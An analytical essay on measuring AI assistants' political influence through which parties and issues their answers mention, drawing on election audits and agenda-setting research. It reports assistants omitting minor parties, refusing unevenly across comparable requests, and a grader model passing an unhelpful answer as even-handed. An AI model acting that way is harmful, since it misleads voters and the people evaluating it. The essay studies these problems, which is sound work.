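# Measuring Political Influence Through Whom AI Assistants Mention

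## Mentions as a form of political influence

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions, including who is standing in an election, what the parties propose and what the election is about. Most public debate about the assistants' political influence concerns the opinions they express. But even an answer that expresses no opinion mentions some parties, politicians and issues and leaves out others, which may affect how a reader thinks about an election.

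Suppose a voter in a country with seven parties asks an assistant what is at stake in next month's election. The assistant sets out the competing positions on housing, prices and immigration in a neutral tone and recommends no party. It names Party A five times, Party B three times and Party C twice, but never mentions Parties D, E, F and G. Although nothing in the reply is false or partisan, the voter may well come away thinking that only three parties are running.

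The reply has no obvious *stance*, which is the political position a text takes or favours. But the parties differ greatly in *salience*, which is the amount of attention a party, politician or issue gets in a text, whatever the text says about them. The simplest way to measure salience is to count mentions. A *mention* is one appearance of a named party, politician or issue in an answer. A party's share of mentions is its mentions divided by all mentions of comparable entities, so Party A has 5 out of 10, or 50%. Whether that is a lot depends on the benchmark, which could be equal shares for all seven parties (14.3% each) or each party's share of the vote at the last election. *Visibility skew* is the difference between the observed shares and a stated benchmark.

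| Party | Mentions | Share of mentions | Last vote share | Skew against equal shares (points) | Skew against vote shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 34% | +35.7 | +16 |
| B | 3 | 30% | 28% | +15.7 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 12% | +5.7 | +8 |
| D | 0 | 0% | 10% | −14.3 | −10 |
| E | 0 | 0% | 8% | −14.3 | −8 |
| F | 0 | 0% | 5% | −14.3 | −5 |
| G | 0 | 0% | 3% | −14.3 | −3 |

Party B gets far too much attention by the first benchmark but almost exactly the right amount by the second, so any report of a skew needs to state the benchmark used. A skew is not necessarily a fault, since a voter who asks what is at stake may be best served by hearing about the parties that could form a government. A single reply is also weak evidence, because an assistant words its answer differently each time.

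The example has a real counterpart in the United States. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, a researcher at States United, an organisation that works on American elections, says that assistants tend to name the Republican and the Democrat and omit third-party candidates, which leaves voters believing that only two people are running. The underlying study, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, including questions about candidates.

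### Where names enter an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. The developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns which names tend to appear near words like "election". A party that few people write about may therefore start at a disadvantage. The developer then trains the model to behave as intended, typically using sample answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. This stage can change which political names the model mentions, even if nobody means it to. For instance, if raters like short answers, a reply that covers three parties may score better than one that covers seven.

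Many assistants also search the web and use the pages they fetch to write their answers. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) lists this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, among developers' remedies for factual error. A party that is missing from the fetched pages can easily be missing from the answer. The company also places standing instructions ahead of the user's question, which may include, for example, an instruction to treat candidates evenly. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, reports that ChatGPT also draws on memory of a user's earlier conversations, and that even with memory off, a model can often access the user's full name and approximate location. The user's wording matters as well, since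 asking about "the main parties" already narrows down which parties the answer will cover.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one such conversation. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose. When he raised immigration, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions on border enforcement, agency funding, and a specific act of Congress. For her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it said that little detailed material was available and that it had avoided attributing generic Democratic views to her. This caution was respectable, but it meant that Johnson received substantive information about the sitting senator and only a disclaimer about her challenger.

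An outsider can rarely tell which of these stages produced a given imbalance. Companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources, as the behavioural researcher Rafael Batista pointed out to NPR.

### What a political quiz leaves out

Researchers usually test a model for political bias by giving it questions written for people. Some use items from opinion surveys. Others use a political compass quiz, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with a list of statements and converts the answers into a position on economic and social axes. Luettgau and colleagues cite such research for the concern that models lean progressive or libertarian.

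Such a test measures stance on topics that its author picked. Given the statement that taxes on the rich should rise, the model answers "agree" or "disagree". The answer names no party and doesn't show whether the model would have brought up taxes unprompted. The assistant in the seven-party example, which leaves four parties out of its account of the election, could give the same answers to a sixty-item quiz as a rival that names all seven equally often. Both would then land on the same spot of the compass, possibly its exact centre. An assistant with a marked lean on the quiz might also mention all the parties equally often.

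A model with a political lean may bring up the parties it leans towards. Researchers could check this by comparing quiz scores with mention counts across many models, but they would have to collect the counts separately because the quiz does not provide them.

Rating whole answers for partisan slant comes closer to measuring this influence. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races send political questions through their own accounts. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They found an open recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Yet turning memory on moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. The preliminary analysis attributes the difference to what the answers emphasised, since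 sources and tone hardly changed. A test that looked only for open recommendations would have missed nearly all of this. However, the scale runs only from one major party to the other, so an answer that omits every independent and minor-party candidate can still score as neutral.

### How many people ask

In the February 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, with 42% of all adults using them to search for information and 13% to get news. Estimates of use for elections vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, attributing the low figure to Pew and the high one to a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The 8% is hard to check because the question-by-question results that Pew published for that survey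 include no item on elections. The fivefold gap is less surprising given that other surveys differ almost as widely, for reasons that are visible.

Estimates of how many Americans get news from AI depend partly on the cut-off for frequency. According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of US adults in August 2025 got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The total is 9% without the last group and 25% with it. The cut-off matters even more in a Gallup poll of May 2026. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) leads with the 7% who rely on AI tools for news and information a great deal or a fair amount, but 57% said they do not use AI for news at all, which leaves roughly four in ten who use it at least a little.

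Surveys also differ in what they count as political use. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day and another 11% at least once a week. Only 4% said they go first to a chatbot to check whether a piece of midterm news is true, compared with 37% who go first to an internet search. In May, caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reported that 15% of registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That figure reflects what respondents expected to do, and it fell to 9% among those undecided about their vote for Congress.

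Question wording also affects these estimates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) has the highest figure in this group, with about 44% of 1,000 US adults using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, mostly to check a claim or read up on a current issue. The other 56% said they never do. But Verasight asked people for their reasons "when using" chatbots this way and listed "never" as one of the choices, which assumes use and probably inflates the figure. In the same survey, 63% were uncomfortable with the idea of a chatbot helping them choose a candidate.

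The clearest demonstration comes from Britain, where one survey asked the same sample about chatbots in two ways. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. Asked which sources of political information they had used in the previous four weeks, 9% picked chatbots. Of the 1,024 chatbot users in the sample, 32% said they used chatbots for current affairs or political issues, which is 13% of the whole sample. Some people seem not to think of a chatbot as a "source" until they are asked about chatbots specifically.

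Using chatbots to inform a vote is rarer. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey taken the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, in which 71% of respondents never used chatbots for election purposes. About one in ten had used one to look up policies, candidates or leaders, and 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for (13% among those aged 16 to 24).

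All of these figures are self-reported. Together they suggest that about one in ten adults in the United States and Britain deliberately consults an assistant about an election, and that several times as many occasionally discuss politics with one. Neither group includes people who see an AI-written answer without asking for it. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and in caucusai's poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody has established how many political searches produce such a summary.

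### From a mention to a judgment

For uneven mentions to influence politics, four things have to happen in order:

1. The assistant mentions some parties, politicians or issues more than a stated benchmark would lead one to expect.
2. Users notice the mentions, in the plain sense that they read them and take them in.
3. An issue comes to seem more important to those users, or a party or politician more familiar.
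4. That change alters a judgment: which parties they consider, how they rate a leader, how they vote.

Any step in this chain can fail. An assistant's skews may cancel out across answers. Users may skim the answers, or they may already know that seven parties are running and ask about the four the assistant left out, as Johnson might have done in his hours of follow-up questions. A voter may also learn a party's name without thinking any better of the party.

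Some evidence on the second link comes from assistants themselves. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by about the same amount in both groups, so people do take in what a chatbot tells them. The experiment provides little evidence on the third link, because the researchers assigned the topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice, COVID-19) and so held fixed what a skew would change. In their survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral, which is a reason to think that users seldom correct for a skew. A missing party is also much harder to spot than a loaded adjective, since nothing on the screen points to it. Most of the causal evidence for the third and fourth links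 comes from newspapers, television and search engines, and it is unclear whether it carries over to assistants.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect could shrink at each step. If 15% of 100,000 voters ask an assistant about the election, half of them take in the skewed mentions, a tenth of those come to see an issue or party differently, and a tenth of those change their vote, then 75 people vote differently. caucusai argues that even a small group of active users could decide a close race, and 75 votes in 100,000 have decided some. But the group can affect the result only if its members move in the same direction. In a varied press, editors favour different parties, so their influence partly cancels out. Assistants may differ in this respect. According to Pew Research Center, 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, and if it leaves out the same four parties whoever is asking, the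 omissions will not average out and their small effects could add up.

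## How salience differs from endorsement, tone and framing

An assistant can name Party A five times without endorsing it, and may mention the party only to list its failures in office. Researchers studying newspapers and television faced this problem long before chatbots, and responded by splitting "bias" into several quantities that can vary independently.

### Types of bias in news coverage

A widely used division of media bias into three types comes from D'Alessio and Allen (2000), who pooled 59 quantitative studies of partisan bias in the coverage of US presidential campaigns since 1948. *Gatekeeping bias* is a preference for running stories from one party rather than the other. *Coverage bias* concerns how much attention each party gets, measured in practice by the length of newspaper articles or the time on television, according to *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias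 of News Media* (2021). *Statement bias* concerns how favourable the coverage is. The pooled studies showed no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and almost none in newsmagazines, while television network news had small coverage and statement biases that were probably insubstantial. Individual newspapers could still be biased, since leanings in opposite directions can cancel out in an industry average.

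Eberl, Boomgaarden and Wagner (2015), in *One Bias Fits All?*, distinguished three kinds of bias in Austrian newspapers. *Visibility bias* concerns the salience of political actors, *tonality bias* concerns how the coverage evaluates them, and *agenda bias* concerns whether parties appear in connection with the issues they would prefer to discuss. Measuring agenda bias requires a record of those preferred issues, so they analysed 1,922 party press releases from the 2013 election campaign alongside 6,970 items in eight newspapers. Tonality and agenda bias affected readers' party preferences, whereas visibility bias had no clear effect.

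The two sets of terms overlap, and all of them carry over to an assistant's answer about the seven-party election:

| Term | What researchers compare | Example in an assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage or visibility bias | How much attention each party gets | Party A appears five times, Party C twice |
| Statement or tonality bias | How favourably the text describes each party | Party A is "experienced", Party C "untested" |
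| Gatekeeping bias | Which of the available stories or messages get in at all | Party A's housing plan appears, Party D's does not |
| Agenda bias | Whether a party appears alongside the issues it campaigns on | A party that campaigns on climate comes up only under pensions |

Salience is how often a person is mentioned. *More Voices Than Ever?* (2011), a study of how often American news outlets and blogs referred to members of Congress, treats an imbalance in mentions as a form of bias, whatever the stance towards the person. That seems hasty, since a Senate leader does more newsworthy things than a first-term member.

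Gatekeeping is the hardest of the four to measure in the press. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) calls the task infeasible because no information is available about the stories editors rejected. Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer (2017), in *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, partly solved this problem by using 1,496 press releases from the same Austrian campaign as a list of what newspapers could have reported. They used cheating-detection software to find overlaps with 6,512 news reports and checked the matches by hand. Newspapers were more likely to pick up messages from parties their readers favoured, and the effect was larger for messages with high news value.

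With an assistant, part of this problem disappears. Anyone can compare the answer with the ballot paper, which lists every party it could have named, and see that Party D is missing. No comparable list exists for the arguments the answer could have made.

### Framing, stance and endorsement

A text can give every party the same space and the same polite tone and still present an issue in a way that suits one of them. This is *framing*. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in describing it as the selection of certain aspects of an issue, including the definition of the problem, its cause, moral judgments and proposed remedies. For example, a text supporting harsher criminal sentences might stress victims, public order or the authority of the state. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on automated news analysis,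 describes framing as the way an outlet structures a narrative about an event after choosing to cover it.

Framing can help a party that the text never names. An answer that treats burglary as a failure of policing favours whoever promises more police, while one that treats it as a result of poverty favours someone else, even though both give crime the same number of words. Framing is hard to separate from salience at a fine level of detail, because stressing one aspect of an issue gives that aspect more attention. The distinction depends on the unit of counting. The choice between policing and poverty is framing if a researcher counts "crime" as a single issue, but a difference in salience if the researcher counts "policing" and "poverty" separately.

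A warm tone does not establish endorsement. A newspaper may cover a candidate warmly throughout a campaign and endorse nobody. It may also endorse a party while criticizing it: "Party B has run the health ministry badly, but it is the only party that would keep the hospital open, so it deserves your vote." A stance on policy is not an endorsement either, because a writer can argue for rent control without telling readers which party to support.

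### Hard cases

A party that appears only as a target of criticism gains salience but receives no endorsement. For example, an answer about corruption might name Party E four times, each time in connection with a convicted minister. A count of mentions will put Party E near the top, and a reader who took that count as a measure of favour would mistake criticism for support. Reporting tone next to the count prevents this mistake. The criticism doesn't endorse Party E's rivals either, unless the answer also says that they deserve the votes Party E should lose.

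The question "which leaders are strongest on immigration?" is harder to classify because it already contains a judgment, which the reply attaches to whoever it names. The classification depends on how the assistant interprets "strongest". If it takes the word to mean "strictest" and lists the leaders who want the lowest numbers, it is describing their positions, and the mentions count only as salience. If it takes the word to mean "best", it is also praising those leaders on one issue, and the praise becomes an endorsement when the user has said that immigration will decide their vote. A reply that quotes a poll about which leaders the public trusts reports the public's judgment, but it still gives the user a name.

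A list of "the best parties" is a clearer case. It gives the listed parties salience and also endorses them, at least over those it leaves out. It doesn't choose among the listed parties, so endorsing two parties out of seven is much more informative than endorsing six. The same names in the same order under the heading "the main parties" would give those parties salience without endorsing them.

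The order in which an answer names parties is part of salience, because a reader who stops early sees the first party and not the seventh. A simple count of mentions misses this. Order becomes endorsement when the answer ranks the parties by merit or the user asked for a ranking, but not when the list is alphabetical. Order can also affect tone within a sentence. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, point out that describing a speech as well received but containing controversial claims sounds worse than describing it as containing controversial claims but well received.

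A refusal to name anyone, taken alone, gives no party salience and endorses none. But an assistant may decline to recommend a party and then name several, which is a refusal to endorse but not to mention. Refusals may also be uneven. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it produced a ten-point critique, but it declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. Readers can see the difference only by comparing the two replies. Automated graders can miss such differences. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one sounded helpful and neutral without engaging with the request.

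An answer can mention every party equally often and still omit one side's argument. For example, an answer on rent control might name all seven parties once and explain how a cap protects tenants, but not mention the concern that landlords would build less. The arguments then have unequal salience despite the even party counts, and the answer leans towards a stance on the policy. It doesn't endorse a party unless it also links the argument about tenants to that party and suggests that the party deserves support for it.

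### When a short list works as a recommendation

There are good reasons to distinguish mentions from endorsements. An accurate account of an election has to name the people in it, and it will often name the governing party most because that party has done most. A text may also mention a party to correct a rumour about it or to explain that it isn't standing. One way to check whether a statement endorses a party is to add a denial. "Parties A, B and C lead the polls, though none of them deserves your vote" is coherent, so its first half does not endorse any of them.

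Assistants' actual answers also show that a party can be mentioned often without being recommended often. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* summarises a study by researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights, who sent 1,220 queries to five assistants in January 2026, each asking directly which party to vote for. The conservative People's Party (PP) had a visibility of 96.3% but a recommendation score of 28.2, far behind the Socialists (PSOE). The summary doesn't define the score's scale, so the size of the gap means little, but the order of the parties is clear enough. The far-right party Vox was also mentioned often but received under 6% of express recommendations. Treating mentions as support would therefore have overstated the assistants' support for the PP.

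One objection to separating salience from endorsement is that mentioning a party can act as a recommendation when someone has asked for advice. For example, a tenant might say that rents are their main worry and ask whom to vote for. If the assistant replies that it cannot recommend a party but adds that Parties A, B and C have detailed housing plans, the tenant is likely to take those names as suggestions. Eva Simon of the civil liberties group Liberties, which tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election campaign, argues that telling voters which party fits their views can influence whom they support. The assistants in that test sometimes left out relevant parties and sometimes suggested ones that weren't competing, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*.

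A list can favor some parties without praising them. If our tenant picks at random from all seven parties, each has a 14% chance of being chosen. Picking at random from only the three the assistant named raises that chance to 33% for each of them and reduces it to zero for the other four. Real voters have their own views and will not choose so passively, but to the extent that they rely on the list, the missing parties are at a disadvantage.

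This objection is correct, but only when the user wants advice and the list leaves out some parties. If the assistant had described the housing plans of all seven, the tenant would still have had to choose. The criterion for the list also matters. If A, B and C are the only parties that have published a housing plan, the list is factual and the tenant can check it, although it may still steer the vote. A coder therefore has to read the question as well as the answer to decide whether the answer endorses a party, and would do best to record short lists given to people seeking advice separately from both bare mentions and open recommendations.

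### Three election studies and the mentions they miss

Several recent studies have tested assistants on real elections in countries with many parties. They measured stance or recommendations, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence on mentions.

In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues collected 148,302 texts from six models in the weeks before the September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy propositions, mostly from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches and opinion pieces, and wrote each combination in neutral, positive and negative forms. Another model labelled every text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. They converted the labels into scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them across the writing tasks to get each model's position on each proposition.

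For example, when Grok was asked the neutral form of whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, 11 of its 77 answers were only pro, 1 was mostly pro, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly con, 20 were only con and 3 were refusals. Leaving out the refusals, its position is (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46. In the voting guides, the Left Party is at +2, the Liberals at −1 and the Social Democrats at −2. Grok is therefore about 2.5 points from the Left Party, 1.5 from the Social Democrats and 0.5 from the Liberals.

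The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 across the 97 propositions on which every party had a position. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. The scale may contribute to this because no party can score 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would be 1 or 2 points from every party on every proposition, and its "closest" party would be the one with the mildest answers. Two human coders were due to check a sample of the labels but had not finished.

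None of these figures depends on whom the texts mention. An essay in favour of tougher criminal sentences gets the same label whether it names the Sweden Democrats eight times or names no party at all. Someone could still count the party names in the existing texts. But that wouldn't measure which issues the models raise on their own, because the researchers chose every topic.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) comes closer to the question of whom assistants put forward. It describes a test of models from several developers in February and March. The models' answers to statements from Danish candidate tests placed them at the centre or to the left of it. The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The Red–Green Alliance,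 the Moderates and Liberal Alliance came up disproportionately often, while some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as first choice.

A first choice is a recommendation, so this part of the study measures endorsement fairly directly, but it captures little of the rest of the answer. If a model put Venstre second for every voter, Venstre would appear in every reply but score zero on first choices, the same as a party the model never named. The two outcomes would be very different for a voter who had barely heard of either party.

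The Spanish team repeated its January study before the general election of 29 November 2026. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), the team asked six assistants 61 questions in four languages and collected 1,464 answers. Only 10.2% contained a direct recommendation. Another 7.7% offered a range of options ranked by the user's priorities, which closely matches the short list in the previous section's objection. Grok recommended a party in 40.6% of its answers. ChatGPT did so in 14.3%, down from 43% in January, and Claude and Gemini in under 1%.

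Even the "direct recommendations" often named more than one party: the 149 answers that recommended a party made 280 recommendations, nearly two each on average. The Socialists received 23.6% of these and the PP 15.7%. Cristina Aced, one of the researchers, told Catalan News that an answer can guide a voter's decision without a direct recommendation, by linking priorities to parties.

The remaining 82.2% of answers combine those that described the parties without favouring any, those that named no party, and outright refusals. Grouping them loses information about mentions, because an assistant that described three parties evenly would be counted the same as one that named none. In the January wave, Gemini declined to recommend a party in more than 90% of cases but still mentioned about five parties per answer. Perplexity and Copilot declined just as often but named only two or three.

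The language of the question also affected which parties appeared. Answers in Catalan named 4.78 parties on average, compared with 3.82 in Spanish. Regional parties came up more in their own languages, although the Socialists led the recommendations in all four languages. Sànchez Clivillé (2026), in *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez*, reports that the team sent the January questions through a software connection that did not use users' memory or location, so a real user in Bilbao might have seen a different set of parties.

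### How evaluations score selective coverage

Developers and researchers recognise that an answer can mislead by what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A grader model scores the answers on five axes. One of these, "asymmetric coverage", applies when an answer stresses one perspective or omits others even though several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for only one side. Separate axes cover expressing political opinions as the model's own and refusing without a valid reason. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms of bias OpenAI found.

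The category covers perspectives, not names. An answer on housing could easily pass by giving equal space to the cases for building and for rent control, even if it illustrated both with Parties A and B and left out five other parties. OpenAI also excluded web search from the evaluation, although fetched pages are one of the main ways names enter an answer. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate doesn't rule out uneven mentions of parties.

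*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this scheme. Three judge models placed each answer between −10 (extreme left) and +10 (extreme right), and separately flagged how it favoured a side. A "selection bias" flag marks an answer that presents one side's facts or arguments and omits the other's. A "framing bias" flag marks loaded contrasts and uneven hedging. In principle, this separates selection, framing and stance, which improves on a single score. But like the Princeton project's scale, the method has only two sides, so it can miss the absence of a centrist or regional party.

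Phan and colleagues give a model the same instruction about each of two counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. A judge model then uses a list of 38 techniques to check the two replies for unequal treatment. "Emphasis manipulation" is one of the patterns they identify. The most consistent of the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% on rhetorical symmetry. Comparing the replies exposes slants that look defensible in any single answer. It cannot show whether the model would have mentioned Reagan on its own, because his name is already in the prompt.

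Schemes that rely on a judge model have a further weakness, because the model's ratings can shift with the definition of bias it is given. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people and four language models to rate the same set of news articles for political bias, and varied whether the definition concerned slant, coverage or framing. Changing the definition moved people's average ratings by at most 0.19 points on a six-point scale, but moved GPT-4o's by up to 0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 0.40. A developer who asks a judge model to rate "political bias" may therefore get a number that depends heavily on which kind the instructions describe. Checking whether an answer names a party is much simpler, because a program can compare the text with the ballot paper without using a judge model.

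## Agenda-setting and what people think important

An audit might show that an assistant brings up immigration far more often than housing. That matters politically only if its users come to think immigration is more important. Researchers have spent half a century studying how newspaper and television coverage affects which issues people think important, an effect they call *agenda-setting*. The hypothesis is that the public adopts the media's order of priority. If the news gives most space to crime, less to prices and least to schools, its audience will tend to rank the three issues in that order, whatever they think should be done about them.

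The American journalist Walter Lippmann sketched the idea of agenda-setting in 1922. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, recount why it gained ground later. Social scientists of the 1940s expected propaganda to change people's minds but found that it mostly reinforced existing views, so perhaps the media's influence lay elsewhere. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in the 1960s that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

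"Agenda" here means a ranking of issues by the attention they get. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* stresses that the word implies no hidden motive, since a news organisation's agenda results from countless daily decisions by many journalists. Researchers usually measure the public's agenda by asking some version of a long-standing Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country. Later work also covers which *attributes* of issues and candidates the media emphasise. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) acknowledges that this brings it close to the study of framing.

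### The Chapel Hill study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first empirical test during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published it in 1972. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet decided how to vote and so seemed most open to campaign news. They asked each voter which issues mattered most, regardless of what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political coverage from the newspapers, news magazines and television bulletins that reached the town.

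They then sorted the voters' answers and the news items into the same 15 categories, and divided the news into major and minor items by length and position. A lead story was major, for example, and a short report on an inside page was minor. The main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights.

The correlation between the voters' priorities and the media's emphasis was +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

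This doesn't show that the media caused the voters' priorities, because data from a single point in time can't rule out other explanations. Editors want readers, so they may have printed stories about law and order because people in North Carolina were already worried about it. Events could also have driven both agendas. In 1968, the Vietnam War would have seemed important to voters even with less newspaper coverage.

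The study also compared the voters as a group with the media as a group. If half the voters named only foreign policy and the other half named only law and order, the group would match a newspaper that gave the two issues equal space, even though no individual voter shared the newspaper's agenda.

### Why a high correlation can be weak evidence

Many later studies put the issues in order and compare the two rankings. Suppose the media rank five issues 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the public ranks the same issues 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Spearman's coefficient, the standard measure of agreement between rankings, uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each issue. Ignoring signs, the differences here are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. For *n* issues, the coefficient is

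1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6(2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Strong agreement between the two rankings can arise by chance when there are only five issues, because five issues can be ranked in only 120 orders. One of these matches the media's order exactly, and four more differ from it by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a coefficient of 0.9. A public that ranked the issues at random would therefore score 0.9 or higher in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time, and at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Small differences in ranking also change the coefficient a lot. If the public swaps the media's first and third issues instead of the first and second, it falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

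With seven issues, a correlation must reach +0.714 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-tailed), according to Winter, Eyal and Rogers in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*. Some well-known results fall short of significance. McCombs cites a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, Japan, where the correlation across seven issues was only +0.39. In Pamplona, Spain, residents' six major concerns had correlations of +0.90 with the leading local newspaper, +0.72 with the second newspaper and +0.66 with television news. The threshold for six issues is about +0.83, so only the correlation with the leading newspaper is significant.

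Chance can't explain the whole literature, though. McCombs counts more than 300 published studies and says the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of +0.50 or higher, whereas random rankings would give negative correlations as often as positive ones. Unless researchers left many failures unpublished, the media and public agendas do tend to match. But correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show which agenda follows the other.

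Combining issues can also hide an effect. Winter and colleagues compared front-page stories in the *Toronto Star* with four Gallup polls from 1977 and 1978. For national unity, which at the time mainly concerned Quebec, the number of stories two to four months before a poll correlated at above +0.9 with the percentage of Canadians who called it the most important issue. For inflation, the correlations varied erratically from month to month, and for all the issues combined, none was significant. The researchers suggest that people notice inflation whenever they shop but depend on the news for distant issues. This explanation is plausible and agrees with earlier American work, though the researchers concede that four polls are very few. If the same holds for assistants, frequent mentions of foreign policy should shift users' priorities more than frequent mentions of rent, at least among users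 who pay rent.

### Experiments that changed the news

Iyengar and colleagues tested experimentally whether news coverage of a problem makes people more concerned about it. In November 1980 and February 1981, they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to come to Yale University and watch what the residents believed was the previous evening's television news. The researchers had cut some stories from the recordings and inserted others from an archive. Before the first viewing and again a day after the last, participants answered four questions about each of several national problems. Their answers were combined into an importance score from 4 to 20 for each problem.

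In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defences, spread over four days, and 15 people saw no defence stories. The researchers compared each person's final score with the score predicted from their initial answers. On defence, the first group scored 0.90 points above the prediction and the second group 0.79 below it, a gap of about 1.7 points. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems in the group that saw the stories, and its rank did not change in the other group.

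The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15 people, each of which saw repeated stories about one problem and none about the other two:

| Problem covered | Minutes of coverage | Change in its importance among those who saw the stories | Change in the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 15 | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Defence | 17 | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Inflation | 21 | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

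The changes for pollution and defence were statistically significant. Inflation got the most airtime, but its rating barely changed, probably because participants had already given it an average of 18.5 out of 20.

Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not change their priorities more than other viewers did. Viewers who mentally argued with the stories changed their priorities less, and they tended to be the people who knew most about politics. An assistant's mentions might therefore influence users who cannot later recall its answer, especially if they know little about politics.

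These were very small experiments, and smaller than they look, because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a condition. A bigger problem for the present question is that the stories had a message. They said that American defences were inadequate, and a viewer who believes that has a good reason to rank defence higher, even if attention alone has no effect. The comparison group saw no defence stories at all, when a cleaner test would have shown it equally long stories about how strong the defences were. So the experiments show that alarming coverage of a problem makes it seem more important, but not how much of the effect comes from the amount of coverage and how much from the alarm. (They also tested priming, the effect of attention on which issues people use when they judge politicians.)

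*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a much larger experiment outside the laboratory, for which the researchers worked with 48 mostly small American media outlets over several years. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which of the two would carry the articles. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted Twitter posts about the policy area in both weeks of each trial.

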